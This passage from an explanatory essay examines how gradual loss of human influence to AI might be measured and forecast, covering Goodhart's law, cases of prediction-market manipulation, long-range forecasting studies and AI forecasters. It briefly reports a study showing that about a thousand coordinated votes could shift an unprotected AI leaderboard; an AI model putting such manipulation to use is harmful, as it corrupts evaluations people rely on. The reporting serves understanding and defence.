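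The other explanation is that leaders now attack democracy in ways that are harder to count. Little and Meng reply that subtle methods should still help leaders win elections, but leaders weren't winning more often. In effect, they use election results as a surrogate endpoint, since banning a party, capturing the media and appointing loyal election officials are all meant to keep leaders in power.

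This is a good way to choose a proxy, but it has a weakness that Little and Meng recognise. Suppose incumbents would win 60% of fair elections. They then start to govern worse, which would lower their win rate to 50%, but they cheat enough to keep it at 60%. The proxy stays the same, even though a sixth of their victories now depend on cheating. Little and Meng know of no evidence that this has happened. They also find that weighting countries by population makes recent trends look worse, though this depends heavily on India and China.

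Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, defends its finding of 17 years of decline and attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side uses. In a rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng observe that none of their critics disputes the flat trend in the objective measures. The remaining argument is mostly about what those measures leave out. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues propose a compromise: work out how observable facts map onto experts' ratings, then use the facts to estimate what the ratings should be. Applying this method to human influence would require a long record of ratings, which nobody has yet.

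Human influence also has no equivalent of an election, a single public result that should eventually reflect most kinds of loss. Organisers who forecast both a statistic and a panel's rating should therefore decide beforehand what evidence they will collect if the two diverge. Suppose the panel's rating of the licensing agency fell from 70 to 55 while employees continued to sign every decision. The auditor could then plant another 50 errors. If employees caught only 10% of them, that would suggest the panel had noticed a real loss of influence that the signature count missed. If they caught 90%, the panel might only have become more pessimistic, or employees might have lost influence over the rules while still applying them well. To check for the second possibility, the auditor would have to find out who had written the latest rules.

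## How a proxy is distorted once people act on it

A proxy that tracks human influence well today may stop doing so once people have a reason to move it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Critics worry that a prominent forecasting question would create that pressure. If everybody is watching the share of benefit claims that an agency decides without human review, the agency may start to manage that share and neglect the reviews. But forecasters are rewarded for predicting a number, not for changing it, so the danger depends on who else gains when the number moves.

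### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law, each of which could affect a measure of disempowerment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of rational agents, explains the four variants.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. Suppose a ministry tests how many errors each agency's reviewers catch and tells the other agencies to copy the top scorer. If luck accounts for half of the variance in scores, an agency that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. The ministry can correct for this by discounting high scores, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to beat.

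Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes the proxy outside the range where it correlates with what it is meant to measure. An official who overrides 5% of the software's recommendations may well be paying more attention than one who overrides 1%. If the ministry kept demanding more overrides until officials rejected half of all recommendations, many rejections would be arbitrary. This is hard to anticipate because nobody has data from a range that no agency has reached.

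Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, agencies whose employees could still decide claims by hand probably have an up-to-date paper manual, but requiring every agency to print one would not teach employees how to decide claims.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the four types of Goodhart's law and describes adversarial Goodhart as people gaming the proxy for their own ends. For example, a manager who wants to cut staff and still report little automation could tell the remaining employees to open every file and close it again.

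El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing a proxy too far does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. Problems are more likely if the gap is occasionally very large.

### A signature on every decision

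An imaginary agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and its software recommends an answer to each. Employees spend ten minutes on each of 40,000 recommendations. The other 60,000 take effect without human review, so the automated share is 60%. Then newspapers report a forecast that the share will reach 80%, and parliament responds by requiring a human signature on every decision. The agency hires nobody, and its employees open each of the 60,000 files, spend 20 seconds on it and sign.

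| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share of decisions | 60% | 0% |
| Recommendations approved without real scrutiny | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Mistakes among them, if 2% are wrong | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Employees' time spent on them | None | 333 hours |

A question on whether the share will be above 50% now resolves No, although the same recommendations take effect as before. If employees take the 333 hours from the 6,667 hours they used to spend on real reviews, each ten-minute review gets 30 seconds shorter, and the law has done slightly more harm than good.

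Careful wording helps only a little. A question that counts decisions made without an employee opening the file would still give 60% if the law let employees sign 500 decisions at once, but zero if they had to open each file. The share of recommendations that employees change is a better check here. If they changed 1,000 of the 100,000 recommendations both before and after the law, the signatures made no visible difference. But if the ministry made that share a target too, employees could meet it by altering payment dates.

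### Bettors who can change the answer

Economists forecast inflation every month, but their forecasts alone give shopkeepers no reason to change their prices. Similarly, an agency has no new reason to alter its figures just because 300 experts have predicted them. In the example, the distortion came from the law, which the forecast only helped to prompt.

Money changes this if a bettor can influence the outcome. In July 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market, against the former congressman George Santos. According to the order, as summarised in Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), Santos traded on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address. He held Yes contracts when he asked on social media which suit to wear, and sold them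 after the price rose. He later built up a No position and posted that he was watching the speech from an airport. The CFTC put his profit at about $17,500. He agreed to give it up and pay a penalty, but Foley & Lardner (2026) note that he did not admit wrongdoing.

Insiders can also profit without changing the outcome. The CFTC found that a White House teleprompter operator made $107,500 by betting on words in speeches he had read in advance (Binkley, 2026, *Former White House teleprompter operator must turn over more than $100,000*). Such trades may even make the price more accurate. But if the question is about an agency's automated share, the employees who see the figure early may also compile it, which would let them change it.

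Tampering with the source used to resolve a question can be easier than changing the event. In November 2025, people on Polymarket were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. According to the rules of one contract, as reproduced by the market-data site Struct, "capture" meant that any part of one intersection was red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. A later loss of control would not count. During the night of November 15–16, somebody changed the map. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that the edit was unauthorised and says staff removed it before the next day's work began.

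By then the bet had paid out. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market and that some stood to make 33,000%, or a $33,000 profit on a $100 stake. The unauthorised edit certainly happened, but the reason for it is unclear because the institute's statement does not mention betting or give a motive. The institute has told journalists that it strenuously objects to anyone using its maps to settle bets.

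People who establish facts can also come under pressure. In *How Markets Price Reality*, Goodell Ugalde describes how the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian's short report on a missile strike became central to a bet worth more than $23 million. Fabian says bettors pressed him to change the report. Bettors could find the named members of a panel on human influence just as easily.

The largest measured case involves Polymarket bets on whether Bitcoin's price will rise over five minutes. A trader who holds such a bet can buy or sell Bitcoin in the last seconds to tip the result. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, examined the 10% of these periods with the most unusual bursts of last-second trading. When a burst went against a side that had looked at least 90% likely to win, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. They identified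 821 accounts as likely manipulators, with gains of $8.2 million in two months. Because they selected the accounts by their profits, a few may have been lucky. However, the accounts roughly broke even in other periods, which luck alone would not explain well.

The stakes on AI questions are already large enough to tempt someone to manipulate the outcome. According to Struct, people traded $1.83 million of contracts on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. That figure is turnover, and a manipulator could win only what others were willing to bet against her. Some of these markets are resolved using Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows in a simulation that roughly a thousand votes could alter an unprotected ranking. The leaderboard's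 operators have since added defences.

Betting on disempowerment has no comparable stakes. Manifold's market is tiny and uses play money, so bettors are not much of a threat to such questions now. But small stakes don't completely remove the temptation to bet on outcomes one can influence. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Kalshi suspended two candidates for Congress for five years for betting on their own races, though each had bet less than $100.

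### Pressure that needs no market

Institutions judged by a number usually have far more at stake than bettors. In the signature example, reviewing the 60,000 files properly, at ten minutes each, would take 10,000 hours, while signing them takes 333. At $40 an hour, the agency saves about $390,000 a year by signing without reading, and its director can still truthfully tell parliament that a person approves every decision. She would have this incentive even if no one had forecast the share.

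Forecasts can add to the distortion by drawing attention to the number, and thresholds that trigger rules add more. Under Anthropic's proposal, stronger rules for AI companies would start at about 10% unemployment. A firm facing those rules would gain if the official rate stayed at 9.9%, for example because the government stopped counting people on training courses as unemployed. Delaying the rules by a year could be worth more to a large company than any existing prediction market on the subject could pay.

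Question writers introduce a different distortion, because they choose which numbers get attention. They gain by avoiding disputes and annulled questions. Struct shows that one market on the top AI model at the end of 2025, with 531 traders, would break a tied score by choosing the company whose name came first alphabetically. This rule lets anyone settle the question in a minute, but a company's initial has nothing to do with its AI. A question about whether ministers could still reject an AI system's plan would take weeks of interviews to resolve. Each writer gains little from choosing questions that are easy to resolve, and hardly any of that gain is financial, yet a platform could end up with hundreds of questions about leaderboards and almost none about whether ministers can still reject an AI system's plan.

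Forecasters then have to predict the question as written. Someone who was sure that Russia wouldn't take Myrnohrad still had to consider whether the map would show that it had. In the agency example, suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that parliament will pass the signature law before 2030. She expects an automated share of zero with the law and 60% without it. Her average is therefore 18% and her median is zero, and she gets a better score by answering this way. A newspaper might then report that experts expect people to take back control of benefits, although she expects the software to decide the same claims with or without the law.

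### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Officials who act on a forecast can make it wrong, and sometimes that is why the forecast was made. Suppose the chance of a serious loss of human influence is 40% if the government does nothing and 10% if it intervenes, and the government intervenes only when the forecast is above 25%. Any forecast above 25% leads to intervention, which lowers the risk to 10%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 40%. No forecast can therefore be correct.

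A less mechanical government makes the problem solvable. If the chance of intervention is always twice the forecast, f, up to a forecast of 50%, the risk is

f = 0.4 − 0.3 × 2f

and f is 25%. At that forecast, the government has an even chance of intervening, and the average of 10% and 40% is indeed 25%. To find this number, forecasters have to predict how officials will react to them as well as what AI will do. A forecaster who says 40% and causes the government to prevent the loss will get a worse score than one who says 10%, even if the first did the country a service.

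A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In *Prediction markets can take bets on outlandish events*, Ma (2026) reports the economist Kyla Scanlon's argument that people treat market odds on political events as "validation and permission". A minister who reads that 80% of agencies will automate their decisions by 2030 may conclude that resistance is pointless. This is plausible, but Scanlon offers no measurements, and in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) consider the effect of markets on elections an open question. A forecast could influence officials even if nobody bet on it, but officials who do bet have a further reason to push for the policy they bet on.

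*Carroll Mechanisms* mentions a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some markets a government has promised to follow, a fully informed trader with no interest in the policy can gain by getting a worse option chosen. For example, a government might be choosing between two ways of automating an agency, using a market that estimates the chance that officials will stay in control under each. The market estimate is 58% for plan A and 20% for plan B, but the trader knows that the true figures are 60% and 50%.

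If she is honest, the government picks A and she expects to earn only 0.001 under the logarithmic rule, because the market's estimate for A was already nearly right. She does better by lowering A to 40% and raising B to 50%. The government then picks B and cancels all bets on A, so her false forecast costs her nothing, and she expects to earn 0.22 for correcting B. Officials end up with a 50% chance of staying in control instead of 60%.

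### Whether manipulators lose their money

Supporters of prediction markets have a good reply to the fear that rich people will manipulate prices. If a contract is worth 20 cents and a manipulator raises its price to 40, anyone who knows better can sell to her and expect to make 20 cents. That expected profit attracts people who do research. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows in a model that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average, provided other traders are unsure which price she is aiming for. Hanson says in *Rah Price Manipulators* that laboratory experiments have confirmed this prediction.

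Real markets correct themselves less reliably. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly shifted prices in 817 markets and could still see the effects 60 days later, although they had partly faded. Markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate, but a question about disempowerment would probably have none of these. In simulations by Smart and colleagues, a rich and biased trader moved prices only temporarily, but the effect was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd or learned slowly.

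A distant resolution date weakens the correction further. A trader who sells the overpriced contract puts up 60 cents and expects to get back 80. That is an excellent return if the contract resolves in a month, but only about 1.5% a year if it resolves in 2045. Unless the exchange pays interest on her deposit, she would then do better with a savings account.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015) observe that prices lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money, who may not be the best informed. They also see a paradox in the market's success, because public trust in a price makes it more worth manipulating. An agency that stood to save $390,000 a year could afford to lose a few thousand dollars to keep a forecast reassuringly low. On Metaculus it would lose no money, so it is important there to use a median and check for coordinated accounts.

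The reply fails completely when the manipulator changes the outcome or the source used to resolve the question, because her bet then pays and the informed traders lose. People who knew the front line at Myrnohrad, for example, had good reason to bet against its capture. In the Bitcoin contracts, retail traders lost $7.6 million in the periods that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulated.

### What the defences cost

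Using several independent sources makes tampering harder. If each of three sources has an independent 5% chance of being wrong because someone has altered it, a majority rule gives the wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. At least two other organisations map the war in Ukraine, so Polymarket could have used such a rule. But sources that measure slightly different things will sometimes disagree even when nobody has tampered with them, which leads to more disputes. The sources also need to be separate. Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts already used an average price from several exchanges, but this didn't help much because pushing the price on one exchange also moves it on the others.

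Averaging over time worked better. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contracts on the average price over the last minute, so a push in the final ten seconds counts for a sixth as much. Dai and his co-authors found that the accounts they had identified made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that drop would be expected in any group selected for its past profits, but the last-second pushes also stopped deciding outcomes. An annual total similarly protects an agency's figures against a clean-up on the day of the count, but not against the signature law, which applies all year.

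Replacing a suspect source also has drawbacks. In April 2026 the French weather service asked police to investigate suspected tampering with a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, after odd readings on two days when people had bet about $1.4 million on the temperature in Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Polymarket switched to another airport within days. It does not report who, if anyone, was responsible. The switch hardly matters for a daily bet, but a new source in year ten of a 20-year series on automation could make it impossible to tell a real change from a change in measurement.

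Random audits measure more directly what the proxy is meant to track. An auditor who drew 100 signed decisions from the imaginary agency and checked the computer logs would find that employees had spent 20 seconds on about 60 of them. If employees learned to leave files open while they did something else, the auditor would need to plant errors to catch them. These audits cost money every year. The auditor also has to read private claims and keep the sample secret until the check is over, so outsiders can't repeat the work and have to trust the result.

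The argument for rotating indicators or keeping them unpublished is that agencies can't prepare for an indicator they don't know about. Rotation makes it harder to compare results over time, because with five indicators and one measured each year, a 20-year programme would produce only four readings of each. Secrecy is worse for forecasting, since people can't predict a number nobody has described to them. Organisers could also quietly change a secret list to suit themselves.

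Organisers could instead publish ten indicators and draw three at random after the date. If an agency had manipulated three of them, the chance of drawing exactly those three would be only 1 in 120. Everyone would know the list in advance, but forecasters would have to answer ten questions to be scored on three. The method also fails if one easy step, such as adding a signature, improves all ten indicators.

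Keeping stakes small reduces the reward for tampering with the outcome, and some older markets limited each trader to a few thousand dollars. But small stakes also drive away the informed traders who would correct a manipulated price, so a limit can make the forecast easier to manipulate. Kalshi bans anyone with influence over an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale" of that influence. This rule is sensible for speeches and elections, but taken literally, it would bar every American adult from a market on how many American adults use AI for companionship. In an agency, it would exclude the people who know most about how reviews really work.

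The remaining defence is to keep the numbers that people forecast separate from the numbers that officials have to meet. Parliament could require signatures while forecasters predict how often reviewers change a recommendation, and an independent statistical office could publish both figures. The agency would then gain little by distorting the rate of changes, at least until a minister noticed the forecasts and made that rate a target. But Anthropic and OpenAI want public thresholds so that a government has to respond when an indicator passes one. If no law refers to an indicator, people have less reason to falsify it, but officials also have less reason to act when it changes.

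## Whether slow change can be forecast accurately over many years

Forecasts can be uninformative even when the question has a good proxy, a trustworthy source and careful resolution criteria. Anybody can answer "30%" when asked whether software will decide most benefit claims in 2050. That answer is informative only if forecasters would have given a different one had the world been heading toward a different outcome.

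Sceptics doubt that slow change can be forecast accurately over many years. Small events can push a society onto a different course, and nobody can measure them all in advance. It is then hard to tell whether the society will return to its old path or drift further away. Long-range forecasters also get almost no feedback. An election forecaster can learn within a year or two that she is overconfident, but someone who predicts 2050 can repeat the same mistake for her whole career. If a few long-range forecasts turn out well, sceptics attribute this to luck.

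Good calibration wouldn't answer this objection. Suppose 10 of 100 countries let software decide criminal sentences by 2050. A forecaster who gave every country a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but she couldn't tell anyone which countries to worry about unless she gave those ten higher probabilities than the rest. Forecasts about humanity's influence as a whole don't even have a group of similar past cases from which to estimate a figure like the 10%.

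### Old forecasts that nobody can score

The obvious way to test the sceptics' view is to check old forecasts against what happened. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to do this for forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and reports that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to resolve clearly. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no accuracy threshold. Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as that store, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

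Precise wording didn't always make a forecast easy to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15. A question about automation in 2050 could easily be just as hard to resolve, because agencies change what they count.

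Most of the old forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was badly overconfident if they were 90% sure of each one, but not if they were 50% sure. Few of the exercises included a simple baseline for comparison, so a high success rate might only mean that the predictions were easy. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies later checked how the forecasts turned out. The historical record therefore gives little support to either side.

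### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

One study avoids most of these problems. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected decades earlier. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, plus 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. All the forecasters were highly educated. Four of the 13 in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists on nuclear weapons, and 9 of the 34 were specialists on borders.

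The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. It also includes two simple baselines. One predicts no change, and the other gives every country the rate of change that actually occurred, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Subject and period | No change | Actual rate of change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
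| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists were also wrong less often when they put a country's chance above 50% (23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists). Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. They gave 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 41% and 14%.

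These results are evidence that some changes can be foreseen 25 years ahead. Even on borders, both groups gave much higher probabilities to the changes that happened than to those that didn't. But the study is weak evidence of how common such foresight is, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose variables that seldom change and have known warning signs, to give forecasters a fair chance. They concede that any skill they found may come from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The forecasters also rounded their answers to the nearest 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

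The nuclear result also rests on very few events. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate cases, but every declaration in the data came from India, Pakistan or North Korea. Someone who had thought hard about those three countries in 1988 could do well at all three periods from both starting years. The specialists kept their lead when the comparison also included difficult cases such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, so their lead did not come only from ruling out unlikely countries such as Sweden.

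A single event could have reversed another finding. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and non-specialists put it at 13%. The specialists scored better only because there was no war, and nobody knows how close the world came to one.

Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew. A steady 10% risk every five years adds up to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25 years, but people who started at 10% or more mostly gave lower figures for the longer periods than this formula implies. If forecasters did the same for a slow loss of influence, their long-range estimates would be lower than their own five-year estimates imply.

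"Slow" in this study means that change is rare. A country becomes a declared nuclear power on a particular day, after a test that seismometers can detect, whereas officials might lose a little influence every year with no single day marking the change. A steady trend could be easier to forecast, because forecasters can extrapolate it. But the nuclear specialists could draw on known causes, such as whether a country had a weapons programme and felt its existence was threatened, and the engineering of a bomb is well understood. Nobody has a comparable account of what makes institutions hand over decisions to AI. In that respect, gradual disempowerment looks more like border changes, where error grew two and a half times as fast and specialist knowledge didn't help.

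### Why market prices go stale

Prediction markets on distant events can stay mispriced even when traders know the price is wrong, because correcting it ties up money that could earn more in a savings account.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar in the account grows to 1.04¹⁰ = $1.48. A Yes contract pays 10 cents on average, so buying it beats saving only if it costs less than 10 ÷ 1.48 = 6.8 cents. A No contract pays 90 cents on average, so it is worth buying only below 90 ÷ 1.48 = 60.8 cents, when the Yes price is above 39.2 cents. At any Yes price from about 7 to 39 cents, a trader who knows the true chance earns more on average by leaving her money in the savings account.

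| Years until the contract resolves | Prices at which neither side is worth buying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% to 13.5% |
| 5 | 8.2% to 26.0% |
| 10 | 6.8% to 39.2% |
| 20 | 4.6% to 58.9% |

This also explains why prices don't react to news. If the true chance doubled to 20%, the ten-year range would become 14% to 46%. A price of 25% is inside both ranges, so it could stay there while the risk doubled. A trader might still buy because she expected others to push the price up soon, but her bet would then depend on what other traders do.

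The ranges extend much further above the true 10% than below it, so a stale price for an unlikely event will usually be too high. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found the same pattern in real prices. In their study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former exchange, prices for events more than 100 days away were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, with unlikely events priced too high and likely ones too low.

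That study appears in *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that uses the interest argument to explain why market forecasts seemed too optimistic about American democracy. It tracked nine questions from October 2025 to March 2026 and found that the median forecast moved by only 3 percentage points, while experts' rating of American democracy fell by 14 points out of 100. It concludes that people should trust the experts over the markets.

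Commenters found several errors. A change in a probability and a change in a rating aren't comparable, since a country can become less democratic without a civil war becoming more likely. The interest argument doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people stake no money, or to Manifold, which uses play money and long had a loan system. These two sites hosted eight of the nine questions. And if long-range markets overprice unlikely events, as the post reports, they should exaggerate the danger to democracy, not understate it. One commenter also disputed the October price of a Manifold market, which the post put in the 20s and the commenter remembered in the 40s.

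The comparison is also flawed because the experts' 14-point fall, from 67 to 53, took place between November 2024 and April 2025, before the post's forecasts begin. According to Bright Line Watch, which runs the expert survey, the rating was 54 in September 2025 and 57 in February and March 2026. The experts became slightly more optimistic over roughly the five months in which the forecasts barely moved.

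The interest argument still holds for real-money markets, but exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest. In September 2025 Polymarket began to pay 4% a year on long-term political positions. If an exchange pays as much as a savings account, the range in the example shrinks to a single price, 10%. If savings accounts pay 5% and the exchange pays 4%, the range for a ten-year contract is about 9% to 18%. That is much narrower than 7% to 39%, but still wide enough that a lot of news could fail to move the price.

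Interest removes one reason for traders to stay away, but it doesn't pay them to do research. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI companies, other technology firms and philanthropists fund markets on employment and wages in particular occupations. Sponsors would pay traders who post offers close to the current price, so that others could buy and sell easily. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for about 830 occupations, most of them too large for a trader to shift their employment. Separate contracts on AI's abilities would help readers interpret the job forecasts. If traders expected rapid technical progress but little change in jobs, they would be expecting slow adoption.

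The proposal leaves open how much money this would take. Matching a 4% savings rate on $10 million of open contracts would cost sponsors $400,000 a year, and attracting research would cost more. A commenter adds that a few sponsors with similar views could produce a price that looks certain but contains no new information. The proposed contracts run for one, two and five years, so even if the markets worked well, they would cover only the beginning of a change that might take decades.

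### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions in a day and don't need interest or prizes to motivate them. On short-range questions, they are now about as good as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

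*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports much the same from a direct contest on Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Humans still took the top four individual places.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers for the benchmark in 2024, and it extrapolates statistically to compare them with newer AI systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. But the Metaculus contest doesn't depend on the 2024 answers,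 and its result was even closer.

Copying market prices is a more serious worry for forecasts of slow change. ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price for some questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat those prices, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast next month's interest rates, but an AI system that copied the price of a thinly traded contract for 2040 would also copy any error caused by the lack of trading.

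AI systems do have strengths that would help with slow trends. In 2025, de Neufville doubted that they could compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind within a year (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that Preseen's system has read election results in Amharic to answer one question. A similar system could follow benefit agencies in fifty countries, which no human panel would have time to do. But these forecasting contests use questions that resolve within months, so they can't show how accuracy declines over ten or twenty years.

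### Underestimating AI and overestimating its politics

Forecasts about AI have been noticeably worse than forecasts about other subjects. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

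Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many forecasts that were too conservative, a pattern that is harder to attribute to chance than a single event given a 5% probability. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, was 32% by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but the best score was 94% by September.

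These misses aren't independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether it would stay fast. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, so a single wrong guess about the trend made many forecasts too low. He also didn't appreciate that, on a steady exponential curve, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Anyone forecasting a small share, such as the fraction of court rulings that AI drafts, could make this mistake.

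Forecasters may have underestimated the level of AI use at work while slightly overestimating its growth. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. But LEAP's panelists had seen a starting value of 2.0%, not the revised 4.1%. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, the share rose by 1.6 points, compared with the 2 points the median expert had expected.

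Forecasters were right to expect AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This is weaker evidence that they can forecast slow change than it seems, because a forecast of no change does well until the change starts. In Tetlock's nuclear data, predicting no change was as accurate as the specialists' forecasts over five years but much less accurate over 25.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records of forecasting AI earned them by predicting technology, and that politics and culture are much harder to predict. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. He also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, and AI systems that shifted people's political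 views, but these mostly didn't happen as he expected. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, forecast that China would bring its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could predict AI's abilities by extending a line on a graph, but had no such line for how voters would react to job losses. This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting gradual disempowerment, because people don't lose influence to a capable AI system until institutions decide to rely on it. The evidence is a short list of claims, mostly from one person, so it can't show how much worse political forecasts are. But the political mistakes on that list run in the opposite direction to the technical ones. A forecaster who expects AI to improve more slowly than it does, and institutions to react more quickly than they do, might get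 the date of some change roughly right by accident and would then have little reason to correct either belief.

### Experts, crowds and AI on the same questions

Bright Line Watch has come closest to directly comparing forecasts of a slow political change. In July 2026 it asked 568 political scientists about six events from its index of threats to American democracy, and compared their answers with those of Metaculus and three AI forecasters.

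The experts' past forecasts had been too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch used the old results to correct the new ones. For example, if events that experts gave a 40% chance had happened only 20% of the time, a new forecast of 40% would become 20%. Knowing the subject was evidently not enough to make the experts' probabilities accurate, which is another reason to doubt the forum post's advice to trust them over everyone else.

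After the correction, the experts' forecasts were sometimes closer to Metaculus's and sometimes closer to the AI systems'. The experts gave a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. Metaculus gave 17%, and the AI systems gave between 26% and 42%. On whether the president or another official would tell law enforcement to ignore a court order in 2027–28, Metaculus gave 45%, while the experts and the AI systems all gave between 11% and 24%.

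The correlation between Metaculus and the median AI forecast for 2027–28 fell from 0.88 to 0.65 when limited to events that hadn't already happened in 2025–26, so much of the agreement was about whether recent events would happen again. The AI systems also differed from each other, with FutureSearch's forecasts averaging 42% and Preseen's 31%, although both had done well in tournaments. Agreement is likely to be weaker still about a loss of influence to AI, which would consist largely of things that have never happened before.

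Forecasts of the experts' own rating will be easier to score. In July the experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100. Metaculus forecast that the rating would fall to 51 by the end of 2026, and two AI systems forecast 56. The year-end rating will show which forecast of this slow-moving judgment was more accurate over about five months.

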